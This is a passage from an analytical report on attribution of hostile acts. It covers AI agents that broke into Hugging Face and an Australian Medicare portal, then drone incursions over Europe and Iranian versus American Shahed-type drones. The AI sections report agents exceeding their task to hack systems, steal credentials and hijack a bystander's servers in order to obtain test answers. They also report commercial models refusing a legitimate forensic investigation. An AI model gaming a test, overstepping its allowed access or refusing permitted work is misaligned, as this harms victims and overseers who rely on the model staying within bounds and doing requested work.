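| 27 June | – | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents; on-call staff let the test continue | Axios |
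| 9 to 13 July | Agents take about 17,600 actions in the campaign | Unaware of the attack | Schneier |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, having already told law enforcement | Unaware of its own role | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | – | Investigates an alert in its own network and sees no connection | OpenAI |
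| 20 July | Confirms that the evidence matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's suspicions before 20 July are hard to establish. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that the company had suspected a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, because of the agent's sophistication. But the post of 16 July named no suspect. It referred to an "adversary" and to decoy activity, which suggests that the company still thought somebody with a hostile purpose was responsible.

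Reuters gave a somewhat different account of how OpenAI found out. In that account, as relayed by Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, the two companies first communicated on 20 July, and OpenAI realised that its agent was the source because of Hugging Face's public post. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in the reporting but didn't specify them. The accounts agree that Hugging Face had called in the authorities before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Reuters identified the agency as the FBI, which declined to comment.

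Three matches between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings showed that the agents had carried out the attack. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own inquiry had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in which the agents had stored their files. The server name alone could have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI first. But a forger could hardly have arranged all three matches without also planting evidence inside OpenAI's network.

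The companies' first public accounts of the breach seemed to conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's technical report, five weeks later, included all three. Two governments in a standoff might well have taken such a discrepancy for a lie.

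### The Medicare breach

The Australian government learned that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems only when the agent's owner, OpenAI, sent it an email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal OpenAI one, had been assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

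OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government had made it public by 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

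The email arrived 83 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so it couldn't have helped if an Australian investigator had found traces in the portal and asked about them.

### What a skilled intrusion no longer proves

Investigators often infer motive from means, but each step of that reasoning would have misled them at Hugging Face. An intrusion that exploits previously unknown flaws used to take a skilled team and a lot of money. Governments and a few criminal groups could pay for one, and they generally wanted secrets, sabotage or ransom. At Hugging Face, AI agents found unknown flaws, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and copied four private code repositories, all to get the answers to a test. They did much of it over a weekend, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a deliberate choice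 of a time when few defenders were at work.

An intrusion is also a less convincing signal of resolve when AI agents make the necessary skill easy to obtain. Breaking into a rival's network shows some determination if it takes months of expert work. The rival learns much less if an agent could have done it as a by-product of a routine evaluation. The risk of war may still make the intrusion a signal of resolve, but only if there is a sender who knows about it.

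The Hugging Face case also shows that an act can be aimed at a target without any person intending it, though the two usually go together. OpenAI's agents aimed at Hugging Face in every practical sense, but no person did. They searched for credentials, tried several ways in and shared what they found with one another. The agent in Australia was also persistent, moving on to Medicare when the health institute's defences held. Such persistence is normally some of the best evidence that a person intends the result, because an accident, such as a missile launched by a fault, does not lead to a search for a second target.

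Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of hand on the early internet in 1988. The comparison holds for intent, but the worm followed steps its author had written in advance, while OpenAI's agents worked out their own steps and chose their own victim. Any escalation resulting from an intrusion like theirs would be accidental, but it would look deliberate to the victim.

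Agents also make working habits less useful as clues. The order in which an agent tries things, the way it names files and the style of its code come partly from the model, and all of the model's users share them. Suppose A's hackers use one commercial model in 90 per cent of their intrusions, and other intruders use it in 30 per cent of theirs. Recognising that model has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of A's guilt from 50 to 75 per cent. In the earlier example, a routine that only A's hackers were likely to use raised it to 97 per cent. Some human habits would still be visible, such as the choice of targets and the hours at which operators approve the next step, but not if nobody is directing the agent.

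### Records that only the provider holds

In other ways, agents are easier to trace than human hackers. Someone who rents a commercial model normally leaves an account, payment details, connection addresses and a record of instructions on the provider's servers. The instructions are especially useful because they can show intent directly, which traces on the victim's network seldom do. Anthropic could see operators telling Claude what to attack. OpenAI could look up the task behind each intrusion and read much of its agents' written reasoning, so it could tell that they were looking for test answers.

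Providers can also track users across operations, as security companies do with hacking groups. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware research, lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

Agents often leave written records outside the provider's servers as well. Claude documented the stolen credentials and the progress of each attack in structured files. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had hijacked, and used them to reconstruct the campaign. AI did much of the analysis, in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models the company tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A government that plans to use AI to investigate an attack in a crisis would need to make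 sure beforehand that its models will not refuse the work.

All of this is much less help against an attacker who runs an open-weight model, because no provider holds a record. On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't rule out that its attacker had used one. Where there is a provider, an account identifies only a customer, who may be using a false name or a stolen login, and linking that customer to a government takes other evidence. An attack can also pass through a bystander's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents had broken into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had used these systems as a base for the attack, so an investigator who traced it only that far would have blamed another victim.

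Tracing what AI agents did also depends on who can read their logs. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Delangue says he asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' actions. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A Reuters story from September, carried by CNA as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), reported that researchers had found OpenAI agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI's technical report had mentioned that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but said there was no evidence of a connection with the July attack. The choice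 of dates may have been innocent, but a suspicious government would still want to choose them itself.

The claim that powerful AI makes confident attribution impossible is therefore too strong. The Hugging Face investigators had a convincing answer seven days after the intrusion ended, much sooner than any of the official attributions of human hackers described earlier. But they were lucky that OpenAI made the connection while looking into a separate alert about its own network, and then came forward. Their confidence depended on a provider that had records, looked at them and was willing to share what it found. If a state ran an open-weight model on its own machines, with open-source hacking tools, investigators would have to rely mainly on evidence from rented servers and on secret intelligence. Neither the Anthropic case nor the two OpenAI incidents shows how well they would do.

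### If the target had been a military network

Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. That may overstate the danger in peacetime, since Anthropic's accusation in 2025 brought no open crisis between Washington and Beijing. An intrusion into a military target during a standoff would be a harder test of whether a crisis could be avoided. No such case is known, so what follows is hypothetical.

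Suppose states A and X are close to war, and an agent that a company in A is testing breaks into X's military logistics network. Events follow the Hugging Face timetable, with 9 July as day 1. By day 5, X's analysts have seen thousands of actions, previously unknown flaws and administrator-level access to systems that X needs to move its forces. They know of only one state with both the skill and the motive. In 1998, the Pentagon suspected Iraq after much cruder break-ins. X's government would very probably conclude that A had ordered the intrusion, and might think A was preparing to attack.

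More evidence of skill would not correct the mistake. Suppose the analysts think it 20 times as likely that A ordered the intrusion as that an AI agent acted without an order. If the intrusion would be equally skilled in either case, the odds stay at 20 to 1 however skilled the hacking was.

The stolen files could change the analysts' minds. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. Suppose a stray test agent is 50 times as likely as A's spies to take such files. The odds that A ordered the intrusion then drop from 20:1 to 0.4:1, which makes a stray agent the more likely explanation, at 71 per cent. But the analysts would have to recognise the link to hacking tests, and that clue would be missing if the agent had a task like the one in the Medicare case. An agent instructed to research military spending might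 break into a defence ministry and take budgets and stock figures, as a spy would.

On day 8, X confronts A. A's government asks its AI companies, and all of them deny involvement. They would believe this, because on day 9 of the real timetable OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On day 12, A truthfully tells X that a test went wrong and nobody ordered anything. This contradicts A's first denial, and it is also the story a guilty government would be most likely to invent.

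A could try to prove its story by comparing stolen credentials, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. X would be reluctant to show a rival how far the intruder had got, but the two sides could exchange cryptographic fingerprints of the credentials, which would show a match without revealing the credentials themselves. A match would prove only that the agent came from A's company, which A has already admitted. X needs to know whether anyone ordered the intrusion. To find out, it would have to see the agent's instructions and complete logs, including those from before the intrusion, with some assurance that nobody had edited them. Delangue was satisfied that OpenAI had no malicious intent after working with its staff for about 24 hours. X's generals would have much less reason to trust a company in A, and the consequences of misplaced trust would be much worse.

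## Drones over Poland and Denmark in September 2025

A downed drone leaves wreckage, so its origin should be easier to trace than a network intrusion's. This proved true in Poland, where Russian drones crossed the border on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. Less than two weeks later, Copenhagen Airport closed after reports of drones. Nobody found wreckage there, and after a nine-month investigation the Danish police could not say whether any drones had been there.

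### Poland: a known origin and a disputed purpose

At least 19 drones entered Poland from Belarus, according to Deep Cuts, while Edwards and colleagues put the number at up to 24. Polish and Dutch fighters took off, and Polish and allied forces shot down up to four of the drones. NATO had never before destroyed Russian drones over a member state. Most were apparently Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia sends towards Ukraine alongside armed drones, and none turned out to carry a warhead.

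The drones' origin was soon clear because investigators had debris, Russia was using this type of drone in large numbers against Ukraine, and the route ran through the territory of a Russian ally. The model would have been a weaker clue if both sides had been flying copies of one design, as Iran and the United States did in the 2026 Gulf war. By 12 September, Poland had called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and an emergency session of the UN Security Council, and NATO had launched Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defences on its eastern flank. The damage on the ground was harder to attribute, and Polish investigators looked into whether a missile from a Polish F-16 had destroyed a house.

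The purpose of the flights is still in dispute. Russia may have been testing NATO's defences, jamming may have pushed the drones off course, or somebody may have programmed them badly. It is unlikely that so many drones strayed through separate errors. If Russia sent 400 drones towards Ukraine in one night, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of straying into Poland, about two would normally do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a billion. But this assumes that drones go astray independently. Jamming can affect many at once, so the number is much weaker evidence on whether jamming was to blame.

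The other evidence is mixed. Edwards and colleagues note that several Gerberas headed for Rzeszów-Jasionka, an airport that handles much of the West's military aid to Ukraine. Some of the drones reportedly contained Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards. Somebody must have fitted these before launch, which suggests a plan to use mobile networks on NATO territory, although a Polish card may also work in Ukraine through roaming. But Belarus warned Poland that the drones were coming, which would be odd for a partner in a secret test, though Russia may not have told Belarus of its plans. The lack of warheads is weak evidence either way, because unarmed decoys would suit a cautious test but Russia also routinely sends them towards Ukraine.

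Moscow's statements made the purpose even harder to judge. The Kremlin at first denied sending drones into Poland and said it was open to a joint investigation. On 19 September, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and Moscow denied that too. Days later, according to Deep Cuts, Russian diplomats reportedly told Britain, France and Germany in private that the flights were a response to Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian territory. If so, a government that heard both the public denials and the private claim couldn't tell whether Russia had planned the flights as a signal or was taking credit for an accident.

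### Denmark: a "hybrid attack" without a culprit

At about 7:30 p.m. on 22 September, an air traffic controller reported two or three drones over Copenhagen Airport. The airport closed for around four hours. The closure disrupted 190 flights and affected 20,000 passengers, according to Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe* (2025). Over the next few days, people reported drones at several other Danish airports and at Skrydstrup, the air force's main fighter base. *Drones over Denmark* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, also lists closures at Billund, Aalborg and Oslo.

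Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen described the incidents as the most serious hybrid attacks on Danish critical infrastructure so far. "Hybrid" here means hostile acts below the level of open war, usually ones a state can deny. Frederiksen did not name a culprit, and Russia denied involvement. Defence Minister Troels Lund Poulsen said everything pointed to a professional actor, because the operation was so systematic and covered so many places at nearly the same time.

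The Danish government acted before it had proof. On 28 September the military called up several hundred reservists, according to Euromaidan Press' *Denmark secretly mobilizes reservists over drone activity in national airspace*, which cites the Danish broadcaster TV 2. A day later Denmark temporarily banned commercial drone flights (Desmarais, 2025, *Which countries in Europe have spotted suspicious drones in their airspace?*). The government also had to protect a European summit in Copenhagen that week.

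Doubts about the sightings grew over the following months. In late November, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch published a review of 61 sightings in 11 European countries, which found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. According to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025), only four sightings, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, involved confirmed Russian drones. At least 14 had harmless explanations, such as hobby drones, helicopters or stars. For another 40, there was no visual, radar or debris evidence of a drone.

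The Danish military concluded more firmly that drones had been present at its own sites in several cases, though very probably not in all. It based this on soldiers' observations and technical information. *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a public summary by the Danish defence command (Forsvarskommandoen), covers nearly 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October. At one air base, soldiers confirmed a sighting with thermal equipment and tried to jam the drones, without visible effect. The crew of a military vessel reported four drones surrounding it within firing range.

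The command also acknowledged problems with its data. Until 29 September it had titled every report "drone incident", even if nobody had validated the sighting. It had no record of how many drones normally flew over its bases. The number of reports also rose just as it posted extra soldiers to watch the sky, which could have produced more reports even if drone activity had not increased.

B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) relays a TV 2 survey in which eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had reached conclusions, and none of the eight could establish that illegal drones had flown. The Copenhagen police closed their case on 25 June 2026 without a suspect. Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's (2026) Reuters report, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*.

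The military and the police don't contradict each other, because the defence command assessed whether drones had flown over military sites, while the Copenhagen police were looking for evidence of a crime at a civilian airport and a suspect to charge. Neither has said who flew the drones. Michael Hyldgaard, the defence chief, said the evaluation had not examined where they came from, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026). In the command's view, only states can violate another state's sovereignty, so Denmark has to know whose drone it is before it can call a flight a violation.

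### How sensors identify a small drone, and why they fail

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The maximum detection range R therefore depends only on the fourth root of the radar cross-section σ, which measures how strongly an object reflects:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

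If a radar can detect an aircraft with a cross-section of 1 square metre at 100 kilometres, it can detect a drone with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres at about 32 kilometres. In practice the range is often much shorter, because hills and buildings hide low-flying drones.

Birds are an even bigger problem, since they can be as small and slow as a drone. Radar operators usually filter out bird echoes to keep their screens readable, which also removes many drones. Some specialised radars can recognise the flicker that spinning rotors add to an echo, but they are scarce. The defence analyst Patrick Bolder, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2025), said only a few Dutch radar systems could distinguish drones from aircraft or birds. Dutch air traffic controllers generally can't see drones on radar or from the tower, according to LVNL's *Drone reports by pilots*. They rely on pilots, who often struggle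 to judge a drone's height and distance.

Radio sensors detect the link between a drone and its operator. They are especially useful for attribution because they can often identify the model and sometimes locate the pilot. But they cannot detect a drone that follows a programmed route without transmitting, and a drone that communicates through a SIM card is hard to distinguish from ordinary phones.

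Acoustic sensors compare sounds with recordings of rotors and engines. They work in the dark and can detect a drone that transmits nothing, but only at short range, and wind or traffic can drown out the sound.

Cameras and thermal sights can help confirm what another sensor has found, but an image from a single camera doesn't show whether an object is small and nearby or large and far away. An airliner with a 35-metre wingspan at a height of 2,800 metres looks as wide as a 2.2-metre drone at 175 metres.

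This ambiguity is central to a dispute about the Danish training area at Borris. Flight-tracking data suggested that an object spotted there on 28 September was an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, soldiers saw an object, which witnesses placed at 150 to 200 metres, and soon fired 43 rifle shots at it. *Action taken against alleged drones over Volkel air base (the Netherlands)*, a thread on the sceptics' forum Metabunk, cites an analysis suggesting that the target was a passenger aircraft. The defence command checked the air traffic, found no relevant flight at the time of the shooting and judged it unlikely that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft. A radar track or a video with a measured distance could have settled the question, and the command has since said that it needs equipment to record such evidence.

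### The argument for a Russian campaign

In July 2026, shortly after the police closed the Copenhagen case, Edwards and colleagues argued that mistakes, hobbyists and opportunists could not explain the overall pattern of sightings in Europe. They judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin had conducted a drone campaign, and "likely" that ships linked to Russia had launched and recovered some of the drones. They had only medium confidence that the Kremlin led the campaign, because rival Russian intelligence services might have acted separately.

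They drew on four kinds of data: ship-tracking signals, the ACLED database of conflict events, media reports, and interviews with European defence and intelligence officials. They acknowledged weaknesses in each. Ship tracks can't prove hostile intent, ACLED depends on what people report, media outlets repeat one another's unverified claims, and nobody can check what officials say off the record. Agreement among these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ACLED and the media partly rely on the same reports, and officials read the news too.

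Edwards and colleagues counted 144 drone incidents between August 2024 and February 2026, excluding cases they attributed to hobbyists or to spillover from the war in Ukraine. About 48 per cent were over military sites, 26 per cent over ports, power facilities and other infrastructure, and 18 per cent over civilian airports. The average rose from four a month before September 2025 to 22.5 a month in the rest of that year.

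**Launches from ships.** Many of the sightings were near coasts, and Edwards and colleagues found that ships of Russia's "shadow fleet" were within possible drone range of several sightings. The fleet is mostly ageing tankers that have obscure owners and carry Russian oil despite sanctions. One of its ships, the Boracay, passed Denmark during the September sightings. French commandos boarded it on 28 September and found two Russian employees of a private security company founded by former intelligence officers. Edwards and colleagues report no drone among the published findings from the search. In Germany, journalism students matched unusual movements by three other ships to 19 drone incidents.

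Perhaps the best Danish evidence comes from an earlier incident. On 3 January 2025, up to 20 large drones flew over Køge, a port that NATO had used to send troops to the Baltic region. Police officers on the scene confirmed the sighting. The drones disappeared over the bay, which makes a launch from the sea plausible but does not identify the ship or its government.

**Flights near nuclear weapons.** In November 2025, observers reported drones over Kleine-Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, two bases associated with American nuclear bombs. Personnel at Volkel fired at as many as ten drones but recovered no wreckage. It was dark and visibility was poor, and the Dutch authorities could not initially identify the type of drone. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, thought the Kleine-Brogel flights resembled a spying operation but said he did not know who was responsible, according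 to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*. In December, French officials detected five drones over Île Longue, the base for France's nuclear missile submarines.

Such flights carry a particular risk of inadvertent escalation because a Russian agency might regard them as ordinary spying, while the target might see them as preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces. The intelligence would be useful to Russia even if nobody knew who had collected it. If Russia also wanted to frighten governments out of supporting Ukraine, they would have to suspect that Russia was responsible, but they wouldn't need proof.

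On 26 February 2026, the Swedish military jammed a drone about 12 kilometres from the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, which was visiting Malmö. The military assessed that the drone was probably Russian and had come from the Zhigulevsk, a Russian ship in Swedish waters. This is the strongest evidence that Russia has launched a drone from a ship near a NATO military target. But the Zhigulevsk is a state intelligence ship, so the incident shows little about whether commercial tankers launched drones over Denmark five months earlier.

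### What could refute the argument

In reply to Trouw's findings, Edwards and colleagues argue that Europe's sensors were so poor that most sightings would have gone unconfirmed even if they were real. The strength of this argument depends on how many real drones there were and how likely each was to leave proof. The table gives the probability that no real drone would leave proof, assuming that each has the same chance of doing so, independently of the others.

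| Real drones among the sightings | If each has a 10% chance of leaving proof | If each has a 2% chance of leaving proof |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |

If each real drone had a 10 per cent chance of being confirmed, the lack of confirmation is strong evidence against 40 real drones but is compatible with ten. The sceptics therefore have a good case against treating most sightings as real, but their case against a smaller campaign is weak. Poor sensors don't help Edwards and colleagues make a positive case, however, because a sighting that would probably go unconfirmed whether or not it was real is little evidence either way.

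They go further and suggest that a high rate of false reports is consistent with a Russian plan to hide real incursions among them. This makes their theory hard to refute. They also apply a Soviet and Russian doctrine called reconnaissance by battle, in which an attacker provokes the defender into revealing its positions and procedures. On this reading, a drone succeeds if it escapes, and also if NATO intercepts it, because Russia then learns how NATO responds. DroneDJ (2025) describes similar circular reasoning in the public debate, where people who fail to find a drone conclude that it must have been stealthy.

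Their claims about ships are easier to test. Russian-linked ships pass through the North Sea and the Baltic constantly. If a suspicious ship is within range of a base on 90 per cent of nights, finding one there on the night of a sighting has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, under the updating rule explained earlier. At Île Longue, the two ships with the most suspicious histories were 350 and 370 kilometres away, and there is a lot of traffic within that radius. Investigators would need to compare nights with sightings to similar nights without them, which Edwards and colleagues do not do.

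If there is a campaign and it continues, better sensors at places like Volkel should eventually lead to radar tracks, radio recordings or wreckage. If soldiers kept reporting drones while the sensors showed only birds and aircraft, that would be strong evidence against a campaign. An end to the sightings would be much weaker evidence, because Russia might have stopped or people might have lost interest. The monthly averages imply that only a handful of the 144 incidents occurred in January and February 2026, which fits either explanation.

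The increase in autumn 2025 is ambiguous for the same reason. Euronews (2025) reported that German air traffic control recorded 192 drone disturbances at airports in 2025, up from 141 the year before. That rise is much smaller than the one Edwards and colleagues found, though these figures cover only airports and a longer period.

Calling a coordinated campaign "highly likely" seems too strong on the public evidence. The Malmö incident makes it quite believable that Russia flew some drones near sensitive sites. The evidence that Russia was behind most of the 144 incidents is much weaker, and it is weaker still for Copenhagen Airport.

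### Stray drones over the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia sometimes veered off course into NATO airspace over the Baltic states. Jamming is a plausible cause, since a drone that loses satellite navigation can drift far from its route. ACLED expects more such spillover as Russia and Ukraine attack each other's energy and export facilities.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted incidents of all kinds from the start of 2025 to May 2026. That month, a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time, and air alerts in Latvia stopped trains and kept children inside their schools.

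Wreckage from a stray drone could easily mislead investigators about who was to blame. They might correctly trace the drone to Ukraine without realizing that Ukraine had aimed it at Russia and that Russian jamming had sent it into Latvia. In that case, Ukraine would not have intended the incursion.

Lithuania had no wreckage to help it identify an object that military radars detected near Varėna at 4:05 a.m. on 13 September 2026. The object had apparently come from Belarus. It crossed 60 to 70 kilometres of Lithuanian territory in about 20 minutes, at roughly 180 to 210 kilometres an hour, and flew on into Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic. That is too fast for a flock of birds. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian crisis centre chief says drone likely entered airspace* (2026) quotes Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the country's crisis centre, as saying that it was most likely an unmanned aircraft.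 Vitkauskas did not rule out smugglers, whose drones Lithuania had already detected 22 times that month.

The next day, Vitkauskas said that the object was probably not a stray Ukrainian drone, because Belarus and Russia had barely reacted to it. Daily Baltic's *NKVC says Varėna object likely was not Ukrainian drone* (2026) adds that the authorities were considering whether it was a provocation or a test of Lithuania's response. The neighbours' muted reaction is a reasonable clue but not a strong one, since they might have missed the drone or not wanted to admit that it had crossed their airspace. Lithuania had also had recent false alarms. A second object detected on 13 September turned out to be a flock of birds, and a radar trace that set off an air-raid warning in June came from a weather balloon.

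Shortly after midnight on 15 September, Italian jets under NATO command shot down a drone that had probably also come from Belarus. This time Lithuania had wreckage, but the military said it would "not rush to conclusions", according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026). On 3 October, NATO jets took off again after another radar contact, and Vilnius Airport's airspace closed, affecting 12 flights. A search found nothing. Vitkauskas said that the signal might have been an anomaly or birds, but that the authorities had to prepare for the worst while they investigated, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania ends search for unidentified airborne object* (2026).

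## Iranian drones and their American copy in the 2026 Gulf war

Investigators quickly identified the drones over Poland as Russian from their wreckage, partly because only Russia was flying that model in the area. They did not have this advantage in the Gulf war of 2026. The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in a campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran sent waves of Shahed attack drones at Gulf states that host American forces, while the United States fired a close copy of them at Iran. A Shahed-shaped wreck could therefore have come from either side, and Iran cited the copy when it denied attacking some of its neighbours.

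### What tells the two drones apart

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone with triangular wings and a propeller at the back. *Shahed-131 and 136*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the design to the smaller Shahed-131, which was a copy of the Israeli Harpy drone. Russia now builds its own version, the Geran-2, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has used the Shahed-136 against ships.

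The American copy, LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), comes from SpektreWorks, an Arizona company. The United States has been open about copying the Iranian drone. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the Americans had captured one and "pulled the guts out", according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026). The first LUCAS squadron was in the region by December 2025, and Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026) dates the drone's first combat use to the opening day of the war.

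The two drones have nearly the same outline, but the LUCAS weighs less than half as much. The details below come mainly from CSIS, Open Source Munitions Portal's *Comparison of Shahed-131 and 136 UAVs*, Army Technology's *FLM 136 drone USA* (2026) and The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* (2025).

| | Shahed-136 | LUCAS | Source |
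|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.3 to 3.5 m | 3 m | CSIS; Army Technology |
| Wingspan | 2.5 to 3 m | 2.5 m | CSIS; Army Technology |
| Take-off weight | 200 kg | 81.5 kg | CSIS; Army Technology |
| Payload | 20 to 50 kg | Up to 18 kg | CSIS; Army Technology |
| Engine | 50-horsepower, four-cylinder copy of a German design | 215 cc | CSIS; Army Technology |
| Range | 1,000 to 2,500 km | About 650 or 820 km | CSIS; Army Technology; Euronews |
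| Guidance | Satellite navigation to coordinates set before launch | Some have a nose camera and a satellite link | Open Source Munitions Portal; The War Zone |

The engine is probably the most useful part for investigators, because the two drones' engines are very different in size. It is also a block of metal at the back, away from the warhead, so it has a fair chance of surviving. Electronics are less reliable evidence. A satellite terminal of the American type would point to a LUCAS, but its absence would mean little, because the simpler version doesn't carry one. The Shahed's fibreglass wings often have a honeycomb structure, but this helps only investigators who know what is inside the copy's wings.

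Serial numbers are easy to read but also easy to fake with paint. Janes reported that six Shaheds in an Iranian exercise in 2021 had numbers between A401 and A522. A stabiliser from a drone shot down in Ukraine in September 2022 was marked M214 in what looked like the same font, with "Geran-2" added in Cyrillic. Marks on internal parts are harder to fake convincingly and can also date a drone. In April 2023 Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, found a voltage converter in a Shahed in Ukraine with a manufacturer's date stamp from mid-January, so the drone was about three months old at most.

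All these comparisons require a reference sample of known origin. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023), American analysts matched debris from Ukraine to drones from a September 2022 attack in northern Iraq. Iran had publicly claimed that attack, which made the match persuasive despite Iran's denial that it had armed Russia. Experts can also recognise a copy. After examining two Geran-2 wrecks in July 2023, Conflict Armament Research concluded from their design and components that Russia had begun making its own. Russia was plainly launching the drones in Ukraine, so the dispute there was about who had made them, but in the Gulf war it was about who had launched them.

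### The strike on Nakhchivan

Nakhchivan is a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran and is separated from the rest of the country by Armenia. Azerbaijan had stayed out of the war. On 5 March 2026 a drone hit the terminal of Nakhchivan's international airport, and another came down near a school in the village of Shekerabad. In *Criminal case was launched over drone attack on civilian infrastructure in Nakhchivan* (2026), Azerbaijan's Prosecutor General's Office lists four injured people, three airport staff and one passenger. An airliner turned back to Baku, the capital.

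Azerbaijan blamed Iran the same day. Its defence ministry said "technical monitoring" had confirmed that Iran's armed forces launched four drones towards Nakhchivan and that Azerbaijani forces had brought down one (Nurizada, 2026, *Azerbaijan firmly rejects Iran's denial of drone attack on Nakhchivan region*). The reported statement included no radar tracks or launch points. Prosecutors mentioned only two drones, perhaps because they were counting impacts, and said experts were still studying the drones' origin and flight path.

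Even the drones' model was uncertain. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Azerbaijan's president calls Iranian drone strikes act of terror* (2026) described them as Shahed-type, while CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) noted that some outlets had named the Arash-2, another attack drone. The prosecutors referred to "remotely controlled" warheads, which would not fit a standard Shahed-136, but they may have used the phrase loosely.

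President Ilham Aliyev called the strike a terrorist act and demanded an explanation, an apology and the punishment of those responsible. He put the armed forces on their highest alert, and the defence ministry said it had prepared a response. The next day Azerbaijan withdrew its diplomats from Tehran and Tabriz, according to Huseynov's *Iran’s Drone Attacks Strain Tensions between Baku and Tehran*. Iran's General Staff denied launching the drones. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi promised an investigation and, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran denies role in drone attack on Azerbaijan’s Nakhchivan* (2026), suggested that Israel had carried out the attack to frame Iran.

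On 7 March Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised on television to the neighbours that Iran had attacked. He said that after the deaths of Khamenei and senior commanders, the armed forces had fired on neighbouring countries in an uncontrolled way. *Iranian president admits responsibility for attacks on Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan* (Mammadov, 2026), an Azerbaijani report, treated this as a confession to the Nakhchivan attack, but the remarks it reported concerned neighbours in general. The next day Pezeshkian telephoned Aliyev and said that Iran had no connection with the Nakhchivan strike.

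JAMnews' *Drone attack on Azerbaijan* collected competing explanations. An Al Jazeera commentator saw the strike as a deliberate signal to Aliyev's government, which Iran has long accused of helping Israel. An exiled journalist suspected a third party of trying to draw Azerbaijan into the war. The activist Rustam Ismayilbeyli thought an Iranian unit might have acted on its own, under a wartime system that lets local commanders make decisions when they lose contact with Tehran.

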